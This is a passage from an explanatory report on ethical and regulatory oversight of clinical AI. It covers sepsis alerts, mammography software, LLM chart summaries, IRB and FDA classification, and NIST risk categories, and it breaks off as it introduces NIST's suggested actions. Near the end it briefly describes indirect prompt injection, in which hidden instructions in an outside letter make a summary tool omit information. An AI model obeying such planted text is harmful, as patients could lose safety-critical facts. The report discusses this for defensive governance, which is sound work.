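# Ethical oversight of clinical AI in consent, diagnosis and treatment

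## What clinical AI does and who oversees it

Clinical AI is software that uses a learned model to produce a score, label or text that bears on a patient's care. Developers fit the model to past examples, such as the records of patients who did and did not develop an infection, rather than writing its rules by hand. A predictive model outputs a probability or a label, such as a patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Generative AI produces new text, images or audio. In clinics, it is mostly large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

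Most hospitals in the United States now have both generative and predictive AI. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed 2,203 hospitals' answers to a 2025 American Hospital Association survey and reported that 77% used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI. They also call 77% more than double the previous year's rate, but this overstates the increase because the 2024 rate covered only generative AI built into the electronic health record. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) reported that rate as 31.5% in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, and the comparable figure for 2025 is 61%.

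In the American Medical Association (AMA)'s *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72% of doctors named at least one AI tool that they use in their practice. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, reports 81% because it adds the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. All of these figures are self-reported, and a hospital with one tool on one ward counts the same as a hospital with AI in every department.

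### Scores, image readings and generated text

A sepsis score is an example of a predictive model used in treatment. The software reads vital signs and laboratory results as they arrive in the record, recalculates the patient's risk, and alerts a nurse or doctor if the risk passes a set threshold. The doctor then decides whether to examine the patient, order blood cultures and start antibiotics.

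Three numbers measure how well such a tool sorts patients. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Nurses notice this number during a shift because it determines how often an alert is worth responding to.

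Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. For example, two wards might use the same sepsis score, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% on both. If 100 of every 1,000 patients on the first ward have sepsis, the score flags 80 of them and 90 patients without it, so 47% of its alerts are correct. If only 20 of every 1,000 patients on the second ward have sepsis, it flags 16 of them and 98 without it, so 14% of its alerts are correct.

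Clinicians use image-reading software in diagnosis. The best evidence on it comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish breast-screening programme. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and assisted the radiologists in reading them. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

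*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the interim results for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. They recalled 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without, so the positive predictive value of a recall (the share of recalled women who had cancer) was about 28% with AI and roughly a quarter without. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports firmer later results of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without. AI also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and raised sensitivity, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The AI figures measure radiologists working with the software, not the software alone.

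AI-generated text can appear almost anywhere in care, because text can express anything a medical record can contain. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, studied an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and writes the note. One clinician complained that a nearly perfect note had attributed the father's psychiatric problems to the patient. The team traced errors of this kind to vague instructions about who was speaking. Complaints about misattribution fell sharply after they rewrote the instructions and changed the speech-recognition service. The scribe's maker paid for the study, so the account of the repair deserves some caution. The error itself is plausible, and a doctor who read that chart a year later would have had no reason to doubt the entry.

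An LLM writes one small piece of text at a time. During training, developers adjust the model on a very large body of text until it becomes good at predicting which piece comes next. In use, the model takes the text so far, including any instructions and patient record, calculates a probability for each possible next piece, picks one, adds it and repeats. This process does not check whether the finished sentence is true. A false sentence can be just as probable as a true one if it follows patterns common in the training text, so fluency is poor evidence of accuracy. The US standards institute NIST calls confident false output "confabulation".

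According to Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do*, Mayo Clinic cardiologist Paul Friedman asked ChatGPT for published cases of implanting a defibrillator a few days after heart surgery. It returned realistic references to journal reports describing the procedure as safe and effective, but a colleague searched for the reports and found that none existed. Giving the model the relevant documents to work from reduces such errors but does not eliminate them, since it can still drop a fact, merge two facts or attach one to the wrong person.

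Such a mistake is most serious when a patient is giving consent. In an invented example, a hospital uses a chart-summary tool, an LLM that reads each patient's record before a surgical clinic, summarises it, and lists the risks the surgeon should raise in the consent talk. It produces 200 summaries a day. No hospital runs this exact tool, though Richwine and colleagues estimate that a third of US hospitals use AI to summarise charts for handovers between nurses. One patient had a blood clot after an earlier operation, but her summary leaves it out. The surgeon is short of time and works from the list. The patient signs the form without hearing about the risk that would have mattered most to her, and nobody in the room notices the omission.

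### What the four principles ask of an AI system

Medical ethics commonly uses four principles to describe ethical problems: respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set them out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). The principles have no fixed ranking, so a reviewer has to weigh them case by case.

Respect for autonomy means that patients decide what happens to their own bodies, using the information that matters to them. Omitting the blood clot violates this principle even though the patient never sees the AI's output. The principle also bears on whether patients can find out that AI had a part in their care. *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which nearly half of US adults did not know whether it had.

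Beneficence requires that the system help patients, which is a higher standard than accuracy. A sepsis score could be right about every patient and help none of them if nurses had already spotted each infection. MASAI comes closer to showing a benefit than most studies do because it measured what happened in a working screening programme. However, no trial has yet reported whether AI-supported screening prevents deaths, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published from 2015 to 2025.

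Non-maleficence is the duty to avoid harm, including indirect harm. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu et al., 2026), a review of hospital AI governance, describes sepsis tools that vendors and hospitals had not tested well enough on outside patients. Staff received so many alerts that they became slower to respond to patients who were deteriorating. The two duties conflict here because a lower alert threshold catches more septic patients but also produces more false alarms, and somebody has to decide where to set it.

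Justice concerns who benefits from clinical AI and who is harmed by its errors. Conteh and colleagues cite the best-known failure, which Ziad Obermeyer and his co-authors uncovered. A widely used algorithm that selected patients for an extra-care programme underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting it would have raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Justice also concerns access, although unequal access disadvantages patients only if the tools work. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals in the most deprived fifth of areas were about six percentage points less likely to use any AI, after adjusting for other differences.

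### The layers of oversight

Five parties can help prevent a clinical AI system from harming a patient: the product regulator, the institutional review board, the hospital's governance committee, the treating clinician and the patient. None of them follows the system from its design through to its use in patient care.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before they go on sale. Conteh and colleagues report that it had authorised more than 1,451 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025. Other federal bodies have smaller roles. The national health IT office requires transparency about predictive tools in certified record software, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid influences the use of AI through payment and quality rules, and the Federal Trade Commission pursues deceptive claims. Privacy law covers the data, and states add their own rules.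 Whether the FDA would review the chart-summary tool depends on how the law classifies it.

An institutional review board (IRB), which other countries call a research ethics committee, reviews whether research treats its human subjects properly. A hospital that starts using a new tool as part of ordinary care may never go through IRB review. Even research can proceed without it. Shah and colleagues built their test set largely from 736 real clinical encounters, removed the identifying details, and reported that they did not need IRB approval.

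That leaves much to the hospital's governance committee, which approves, restricts, monitors and withdraws clinical AI. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 66% had a dedicated committee or task force accountable for evaluating it. In the same group, 82% had checked at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias, but only 57% had checked most or all of them for bias. Three-quarters named more than one accountable body. Chang and colleagues compare this to the "three lines of defense" in banking, but it could as easily lead each body to assume that another has done the evaluation. These figures cover only predictive models. Everson and colleagues note that methods for showing that a generative AI tool is valid and safe are still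 emerging.

The treating clinician can compare the output with the patient and overrule it. How well this protects patients depends on the clinician's time, training and attention. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, where generative AI drafts X-ray reports, the head of emergency radiology told Mint that he now finishes a report in about 45 seconds, down from 75 at his fastest. He still checks each draft, but people tend to defer to automated output, a habit known as automation bias. Training is also uneven. The AMA found that 27% of doctors had received no AI training from any source.

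Patients are the last layer of oversight and have the least information, but sometimes only they could catch a mistake. The patient whose father had the psychiatric history would have spotted the error at once if anybody had read her the note.

### Why clearance does not settle local use

A hospital needs to evaluate a clinical AI tool even after the FDA has reviewed it, because the FDA reviews the tool for a stated use, on evidence from particular patients, while the hospital has to decide whether to use it for its own patients. As the two wards with the same sepsis score show, a tool can keep the sensitivity and specificity that its maker reported and still be wrong in six alerts out of seven where the disease is rarer.

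Sensitivity and specificity also often vary between settings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled studies of AI reading mammograms on its own and found an average accuracy of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This figure is the probability that the software scores a mammogram with cancer higher than one without. In a new setting, it would probably fall between 0.73 and 0.96, and neither the year nor the design of the studies explained the variation. A hospital therefore can't rely on the average to predict its own results, but it can partly estimate them by testing the system on its own patients and records, which is called local validation.

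The product also changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one FDA-cleared product on Norwegian screening data. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, compared with 87.1% for the older one. That is an improvement, but if a clinic sends every top-scoring mammogram to a second radiologist, the update changes which mammograms get a second reading, even if nobody at the clinic decided to change that.

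The benefit of a tool also depends on how clinicians already work. MASAI's 44% saving came from dropping the second reader for most women. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to drop, and a hospital that bought the software for that saving would not get it, however good the trial was.

No trial of that size has tested the chart-summary tool. Its accuracy would depend on the hospital's templates and abbreviations, and on whether the old clot appears in the problem list or on the fourth page of a scanned letter from another clinic. A vendor's test on another hospital's records can't establish how accurate the tool would be at this one.

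## Deciding which review a system needs

Oversight starts with an inventory of all the clinical AI that staff use or want to use, because a hospital can only evaluate systems it knows about. NIST recommends keeping one, and *From scanner to scalpel* (Saini, Jassar and colleagues, 2026) describes one as part of ARCH-AI, a governance programme for radiology departments. A useful entry records the system's supplier and version, the data it reads, the staff who use it and the person responsible for it. Listing functions rather than products helps, because one product can combine functions that the FDA regulates with functions that it does not.

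Next, the person proposing the system writes down its intended use in one sentence. For the chart-summary tool, this could be "Before a surgical clinic, the tool summarises an adult patient's record and lists risks for the surgeon to consider raising in the consent talk, and the surgeon checks both against the record." The sentence names the patients, the user, the output and the check. If surgeons start using the tool to decide whether to operate, anyone can see from the sentence that they have gone beyond what the hospital approved. Regulators classify software largely by its intended use too, so a vague sentence makes the later steps harder.

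Four questions then determine the review:

1. Is the project research?
2. Is the software a medical device?
3. How severe would the harm from a wrong output be, and could anyone reverse it?
4. Does a person act on the output, or does the system act by itself?

The law determines whether something is research or a device, though not always clearly, but the hospital has to judge severity and autonomy itself. A project can also fall into more than one category. For example, a hospital that tests a new sepsis alert in a randomised trial is doing research on a device, so it needs both IRB review and a check on the product's regulatory status.

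### Research, quality improvement and ordinary practice

In the United States, the federal regulations known as the Common Rule define research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A project has to meet both parts to count as research. Plenty of hospital work is systematic, with samples, counts and reports, but aims only to improve care in that hospital. This work is usually called quality improvement and does not need IRB review under the Common Rule.

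Evaluating the chart-summary tool could be quality improvement or research. It is quality improvement if the hospital compares 300 summaries with the full records to decide whether to switch the tool on. It is research if the hospital randomly assigns clinics to work with or without the tool to find out whether LLM summaries reduce missed risks in general. Once the hospital has approved the tool, a surgeon who reads a summary before clinic is simply practising medicine.

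Publication is a poor test of whether a project is research, though some hospitals use it. A team can publish an account of a local improvement project, and a research project is still research if nobody publishes it. The Common Rule covers research that the federal government funds or conducts, although many hospitals apply it more widely. The FDA also has its own rules for studies that test a device's safety or effectiveness in people.

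The definition of research depends on a project's purpose rather than its risk, so a hospital can give a thousand clinicians an untested LLM without IRB review, while a researcher who wants to interview ten of them about it must at least ask the IRB whether the study is exempt. The Belmont Report, the 1979 document behind the US rules, partly addresses this problem. It says that a new procedure is not research just because it is new, but that radically new procedures should become the subject of formal research at an early stage. Two sensible committees could disagree about whether an LLM in the health record is radically new.

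### The "practice study" in Brussels

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. The team ran an LLM on the hospital's own servers and connected it to the health record, so that doctors could ask questions about a patient and get answers with a list of sources. The ethics committee classed the project as a "practice study", which allowed live use without a formal trial protocol. The hospital's medical leadership then authorised it.

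The team first ran a one-month pilot with 28 senior doctors, 18 of whom used the assistant daily. The hospital then opened the assistant to all its doctors, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations with it.

Griot and colleagues do not give the committee's reasons, but there is a good case for its choice. The assistant was optional, and the doctors kept their usual responsibility for decisions. It could read only what the doctor was already allowed to see, and no patient data left the hospital. The hospital had also completed a data protection assessment and shown the system to clinicians before launch. A trial protocol normally fixes the version under test, which would have protected nobody here because the team was still repairing basic faults. During the first week, the launch icon was missing for some patients and the system sometimes failed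 to retrieve documents.

The objection is that patients lose the protection of a trial protocol, which makes a team state in advance which harms it will count and when it will stop. Griot and colleagues chose not to measure clinical outcomes because they judged that this would need a controlled design unsuited to a first deployment. They relied partly on users to report errors, but users rated fewer than 1% of the answers after the pilot. Nobody can say how often the assistant was wrong, or whether it left any patient worse off. Griot and colleagues also do not report giving patients any notice.

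The team described the assistant as "non-interventional", which seems only partly accurate. During the pilot, a doctor asked why a patient's oxygen level had dropped, and the assistant listed tuberculosis among the possible causes. The doctor said in feedback that the clinical team had not considered tuberculosis and would now rule it out. This may well have helped the patient, but the assistant's suggestions could also prompt useless investigations or draw attention away from the right diagnosis.

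The committee's decision is easier to defend for the pilot than for the hospital-wide rollout, which included students and relied on voluntary reports to find errors. Instead of requiring a trial, the committee could have allowed live use on condition that the hospital told patients about the assistant and that someone regularly checked a sample of its answers against the records, a check that Griot and colleagues themselves suggest for the future. IRB review might not have given each patient a choice either, because US rules let an IRB waive consent for some minimal-risk research.

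The Common Rule also has no "practice study" category, so a US hospital would probably have to separate the two things the Brussels team did. Installing the assistant looks like practice. Studying how clinicians use it and publishing the results as a model for other hospitals looks more like research, with the clinicians as its subjects. An IRB might review that study closely without considering the patients whose records the assistant was reading.

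### When US law treats software as a medical device

US law regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In December 2016, Congress exempted some of the software that helps clinicians make decisions, through the 21st Century Cures Act. To qualify, a software function has to meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
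- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients does not qualify.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency currently interprets these conditions. The FDA issued this non-binding guidance on 6 January and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. Some of the distinctions are subtle. For example, a single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern, so software that analyses the stream is a device.

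The main change in January concerns software that gives one answer instead of a list of options. The FDA still holds that a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction goes beyond a "recommendation", so software that gives one does not qualify for the exemption. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency now intends not to enforce the device requirements. This policy can cover software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. If the same software also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it remains under FDA oversight.

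This is a weaker assurance than an exemption. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the statute and has not defined how a developer should decide that a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". A hospital that buys such a product relies on the developer's judgement and on an enforcement policy the FDA could reverse without a new law.

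The FDA also changed how it treats urgent decisions. In their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that urgency no longer affects whether an output counts as a recommendation, but it still affects whether a professional can independently review the output, because someone in a hurry has less time to question it. For example, the agency does not intend to regulate software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does regulate software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours.

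A sepsis alert is a device because it gives a specific warning about a life-threatening condition and supports a decision that cannot wait. The FDA lists it as one. A hospital considering a sepsis alert should ask the vendor for evidence of FDA authorisation and compare the authorised use with how it plans to use the alert.

The chart-summary tool is harder to classify. It works on text, its user is a surgeon, and the FDA includes patient summaries among its examples of exempt functions, but the surgeon may not be able to independently review its output. The agency recommends that software identify its inputs, describe in plain language how its developers built and tested it, and show when expected information is missing. The tool could also link each risk on its list to the note it came from, so the surgeon could check that risk in seconds. Such links would not have helped the patient with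 the blood clot, because the tool left that risk off its list. The FDA's definition of automation bias includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt, as that patient's surgeon did.

The tool probably still qualifies, especially if the hospital gives surgeons enough time to read the record. But the exemption only settles its legal status. Without FDA review, the hospital has more to check, because nobody outside the hospital and the vendor has examined the evidence.

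### How the EU classifies the same software

The European Union (EU) treats similar software differently. Griot and colleagues classified their assistant as a class IIa medical device under EU law and notified the Belgian medicines agency of it as a device the hospital had built for its own use. The classes, from lowest to highest risk, are I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

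The EU AI Act builds on this scheme. A medical AI system is "high-risk" under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. This covers most commercial software in class IIa or above. The Act separately lists certain uses as high-risk, including triaging emergency patients and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for health services.

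Saini and colleagues summarise the duties for high-risk systems as risk management, documentation, logging, human oversight, robustness and monitoring after sale. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists separately, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including AI that is high-risk because it is a medical device. Device law and data protection law apply in the meantime.

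The classification is less clear for systems a hospital builds itself. EU device law lets a hospital make a device for its own patients without an outside assessment, which is part of the AI Act's test for a high-risk device. A hospital could therefore argue that its own assistant is not high-risk, even though the same software from a vendor would be. The Saint-Luc team chose to follow the high-risk requirements early, which is safer because patients face the same errors whoever wrote the software.

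### Severity, autonomy and the three tiers

To decide how thorough its review should be, a governance committee needs to consider what happens when the system is wrong, not only the system's legal status. A practical method is to take the worst plausible error, which may be an omission, and assume that nobody catches it at first. The committee can then ask how badly the error would hurt the patient, how soon somebody would notice, and whether they could put it right.

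The committee can use this to see how the seemingly harmless chart-summary tool could harm a patient. If the summary leaves out the patient's earlier blood clot, the surgical team may not plan to prevent another one. Correcting the summary afterwards would not undo the operation or the patient's decision to have it.

The committee then asks whether the clinician or the system acts. A surgeon can ignore a summary, but a system that sends prescriptions to the pharmacy acts before anyone checks them. A system might also act after a delay unless someone stops it, and on a busy ward it can easily end up acting alone. Saini and colleagues warn against assuming that a clinician's ability to override a system is an adequate safeguard. A committee should therefore ask whether the clinician will have the time and information to disagree.

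The FDA is considering a similar approach for generative AI. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper that rates a device on two scales. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes one scale for what the device does, from providing information to acting autonomously, and another for the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The agency also suggests assessing these devices somewhat as hospitals assess clinicians, first by testing their knowledge and safe behaviour, then by examining evidence from real or realistic clinical work.

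None of this is binding yet. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the paper is not draft guidance and that it drew hundreds of comments. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that the FDA has given "breakthrough" status to at least two tools that draft chest X-ray reports, but that status supports development and review and is not permission to sell.

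A hospital could sort systems into three tiers based on both severity and autonomy. No law prescribes the tiers below, and a committee could reasonably set different boundaries.

| Tier | What puts a system here | Example | Review before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person decides, and errors are easy to notice and correct | A search tool that finds the hospital's own guidelines for a clinician to read | Inventory entry, named owner, privacy and security check |
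| 2 | A person decides, but an error could seriously harm a patient | Chart-summary tool | Full ethical review, local validation, and a test of whether surgeons notice omissions |
| 2 | A person decides, but an error could seriously harm a patient | Sepsis alert | The same ethical review and local validation, plus evidence of FDA authorisation and a decision on the alert threshold |
| 3 | The system acts before a person has checked its output | A system that renews prescriptions by itself | Everything in tier 2, plus evidence from supervised use, strict limits on drugs and patients, and a named person who can switch it off |

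The chart-summary tool belongs in tier 2, though many committees would be tempted to put it in tier 1 because it "only" summarises. The surgeon uses the summary to decide what to tell the patient, and an omission is difficult to notice. The sepsis alert is also in tier 2 but has a different legal status, so committees should record tier and legal status separately.

The prescription system, like the one Utah is piloting, is in tier 3 even though most renewals are routine. A patient's kidney function may have declined since the last prescription, making the usual dose too high. A doctor or pharmacist might notice this while renewing the drug, but the system removes that step. A committee could move such a system to tier 2 by requiring a clinician to approve each renewal, though this would lose most of the time the system saves.

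The need for IRB review depends on whether the work is research, not on the system's tier. A study of a tier 1 search tool may need IRB review, while a tier 3 system that the hospital adopts as ordinary care may not. A committee that treats "not research" as "low risk" will approve some of its most dangerous systems with too little scrutiny.

### How sorting fails

Even a good intake process only works on systems that somebody submits. A vendor can add AI to software the hospital already owns, without a purchase to trigger a review. For example, an update might add a "suggested plan" box to the record system's summary panel that no one at the hospital proposed, while the inventory still describes the old panel. A small change like this can also alter a product's legal status. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on certain software that proposes a treatment plan for cognitive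 impairment, but it does regulate the same software if it also analyses brain scans. Hospitals can reduce the problem with contracts that require vendors to announce new AI functions and deliver them switched off.

Staff may also use tools that the hospital never bought. A junior doctor with ten minutes to read a long record can paste it into a public chatbot and get a summary much like the chart-summary tool's. Nobody has validated that summary locally, the hospital has no record of it, and the patient's information may have gone to a company with no agreement to protect it. A ban is difficult to enforce on personal phones. Saint-Luc's approach is more promising, because its staff had an approved assistant inside the health record and so had less reason to look elsewhere. A hospital should also ask staff what they use without threatening punishment, because staff who expect to be punished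 will not disclose it.

The hardest failure to spot occurs when clinicians gradually start using an approved system for a different purpose. Griot and colleagues found that clinicians mostly used the Brussels assistant to retrieve information, summarise records and write notes. But 1,643 of the conversations after the pilot (11%, or about ten a day) began with a request for clinical decision support. The share that included such a request may be higher, because the team classified each conversation by its opening message and title, and a doctor who starts by asking for a summary can later ask what to prescribe.

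According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering how an extended conversation with a patient can move from giving information to directing action, and whether advice to "talk to your doctor" makes the output any less directive. The agency also recognises that changes to a device's model, instructions or interface make its intended use harder to limit.

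The chart-summary tool could change in the same way if the vendor added a chat box. A surgeon who read about an earlier clot would naturally ask whether the patient needed a blood thinner, and the tool would probably answer. The hospital would then have a tool that recommends treatment but is approved only to summarise. To catch this, someone can compare a sample of the tool's outputs with its one-sentence intended use each month. If any output recommends a drug or an operation, the hospital can send the tool back through intake.

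## How NIST and WHO describe the risks of generative AI in clinical decisions

Once a governance committee has put the chart-summary tool in tier 2, it needs a list of the ways the tool could harm a patient. It can draw on NIST's framework for managing AI risk, NIST's supplement on generative AI, and the World Health Organization (WHO) guidance on generative AI in health care. None of these documents is binding on hospitals. NIST's are better for organising the work, while WHO's focuses more on patients.

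### Risk as likelihood and consequence

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for organisations of any size in any sector. It divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: the organisation sets its rules and decides who is responsible for what.
- Map: it works out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- Measure: it tests the system and tracks the risks.
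- Manage: it decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each risk.

Govern applies throughout, while the other functions can apply to one system at one stage of its life. For the chart-summary tool, writing the one-sentence intended use is part of Map, and comparing 300 summaries with the full records is part of Measure. If the comparison goes badly, refusing to switch the tool on is part of Manage. The committee can refuse only if the hospital has given it that power, and granting it is part of Govern.

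NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), often called AI 600-1, is a supplement that adapts the framework to generative AI. It is voluntary, and because it is "cross-sectoral", the same text applies to banks, schools and hospitals.

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. For example, if an AI tool writes 200 summaries a day and one in 100 leaves out a serious risk, it makes ten such omissions in a five-day week. If surgeons notice 80% of them, they miss two a week. The likelihood of harm therefore depends on the surgeons as well as the software.

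NIST does not prescribe a formula for combining likelihood and consequence. Many organisations score each from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores, which can mislead. A harmless spelling mistake that occurs every day (5 × 1) would rank equal to a fatal omission that occurs once in several years (1 × 5), so a committee should look at the worst consequences first.

### The twelve risks

NIST names twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Five of them matter less for most clinical tools: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; dangerous, violent or hateful content; environmental impacts; intellectual property; and obscene, degrading or abusive content. Dangerous content would matter more if a hospital offered patients a chatbot. NIST cites studies in which people told chatbots about mental health problems and reacted badly to unhelpful replies when they were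 in distress.

The other seven risks are directly relevant to care: confabulation, human-AI configuration, harmful bias or homogenization, data privacy, information integrity, information security, and value chain and component integration.

### How a false summary leads to a wrong decision

NIST explains the danger of confabulation with a hypothetical case in which a confabulated summary of a patient's information could lead doctors to misdiagnose the patient or recommend the wrong treatment. The case closely matches the chart-summary tool.

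An LLM can make false statements because it produces probable text without checking whether it is true. NIST considers this risk especially relevant to long answers to open-ended requests, and to fields that require expertise or a lot of context. A summary of a surgical patient's history fits both descriptions. "No history of blood clots" is common in notes before an operation, so the model might write it about a patient whose clot is recorded only in a scanned letter.

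The surgeon then reads this line, which is worded as confidently as the true statements around it. A junior doctor who had skimmed the record might have written "no clots that I could find", and the surgeon would have known to look again.

Asking the tool to explain its answer may not help. NIST warns that a model can also invent the reasoning or citations that appear to support its answer. For example, the tool might reply that it had checked the problem list and every discharge letter. Unless the software keeps a separate log of the documents it retrieved, this reply is just more generated text, and it could make the surgeon more confident in a false statement.

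Finally, the surgeon acts on the summary without checking it against the record, perhaps because the last fifty summaries were accurate. The false sentence harms the patient only if this last check fails too.

NIST's definition of confabulation also includes output that departs from the source material or contradicts something the model wrote earlier, but it fits omissions less well. The summary that left out the patient's blood clot may have contained no false statements, so a reviewer could have checked every sentence and approved it. Testing is needed to find out how often clinical LLMs make either kind of error, and the hospital should list omissions as a separate risk so that somebody tests for them.

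### When better software makes patients less safe

NIST uses the term "human-AI configuration" for how a person and an AI system work together, and for the risks involved. These risks include trusting a system too little as well as too much. For example, a surgeon who dislikes a chart-summary tool might ignore its correct warning about a clot.

NIST gives more attention to automation bias, and suggests that people may come to rely too much on generative AI partly because the technology is becoming more reliable. An improvement to the software can therefore leave patients worse off. In the earlier example, the tool made two serious omissions a day and surgeons missed 0.4 a day. If an update halved the omissions to one a day, but surgeons became less careful and noticed only half, they would miss 0.5 a day. Trials have measured how far clinicians defer to AI, but a committee needs to know how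 far its own clinicians defer to its own tool.

NIST suggests in a footnote that human-AI configuration, one of its twelve risks, could be grouped under "misuse by humans (or malicious use)". This is a poor description of what happens in a clinic. A surgeon who has eight minutes per patient and trusts the tool's summary is using it much as the hospital intended. If the committee calls this misuse, it will probably remind the surgeon to be careful, but the surgeon needs more time or a better display.

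### Five more risks that bear on care

Harmful bias includes differences in how well a system works for different groups. NIST notes that an LLM may perform less well in languages other than English or in some dialects, and that people may wrongly trust it to work equally well for everyone. Suppose a patient's old letters are in Portuguese and the chart-summary tool handles them badly. The surgeon might otherwise have asked an interpreter about the letters, but sees a tidy summary and doesn't ask, so the patient is worse off than she would have been without the tool.

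NIST chose to highlight cases like this because the harm is clear. A tool that helps everyone but helps English speakers more is harder to judge. NIST acknowledges that people disagree about which baseline to use for such differences, and it doesn't settle the question. Each hospital has to decide whether it would accept a tool that improves average care but widens a gap between patients.

Homogenization means that outputs become too uniform. The tool might produce nearly the same list of risks for every hip replacement, because that list is common in its training data, and leave out the one risk particular to the patient. If many hospitals use the same underlying model, they may all miss the same kind of risk. A surgeon and an anaesthetist in one hospital may also miss the same risk if each uses a summary from the same model, because the second summary is not an independent check on the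 first.

Data privacy risks include a model revealing sensitive information that it memorised during training, or combining several sources to infer facts that nobody gave it. Even a wrong inference can harm someone. For example, the chart-summary tool might write that the patient is dependent on alcohol because the chart lists naltrexone, which doctors also prescribe for other reasons. If the surgeon repeats the statement in front of the patient's family, correcting it later won't undo the harm.

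Information integrity concerns whether people can tell what a piece of information is and where it came from. According to NIST, high-integrity information, among other things, "distinguishes fact from fiction, opinion, and inference" and acknowledges uncertainty. Most of NIST's examples concern propaganda and fake images, but the problem also arises in medical records. For example, a doctor writes "possible clot, awaiting scan", and an AI tool shortens this to "previous clot". If the hospital saves the summary in the record, next year's summary may draw on it as a source, and the two documents would then appear to confirm each other, with no sign that the doctor was unsure.

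The most relevant information security threat is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model is likely to read. The chart-summary tool reads letters from outside the hospital, and one of them could contain invisible instructions to leave something out. NIST has since begun more detailed work on AI and cybersecurity. Its preliminary draft from December 2025, described in *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* (Farmer, 2026), covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and preparing for attacks that use AI.

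The value chain is the series of suppliers behind a product. The chart-summary tool might combine software from the record vendor, an LLM from another company and a search component that selects which documents the LLM receives. If a summary omits the blood clot, the search component may have failed to retrieve the letter, or the LLM may have received the letter but left out the clot. The first fault requires better search, and the second requires a different model or different instructions. NIST warns that tracing a fault to one component may be difficult. It will be nearly impossible for a hospital whose vendor won't say which components the product contains.

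### Actions a hospital can use

NIST suggests just over 200 actions and gives each a code. The letters stand for the function (GV for Govern, MP for Map, MS for Measure and MG for Manage), and the numbers identify the subcategory and the action. Not all the actions apply to every organisation, and many are better suited to companies that train models than to hospitals that buy them. Eight are particularly useful for clinical AI.

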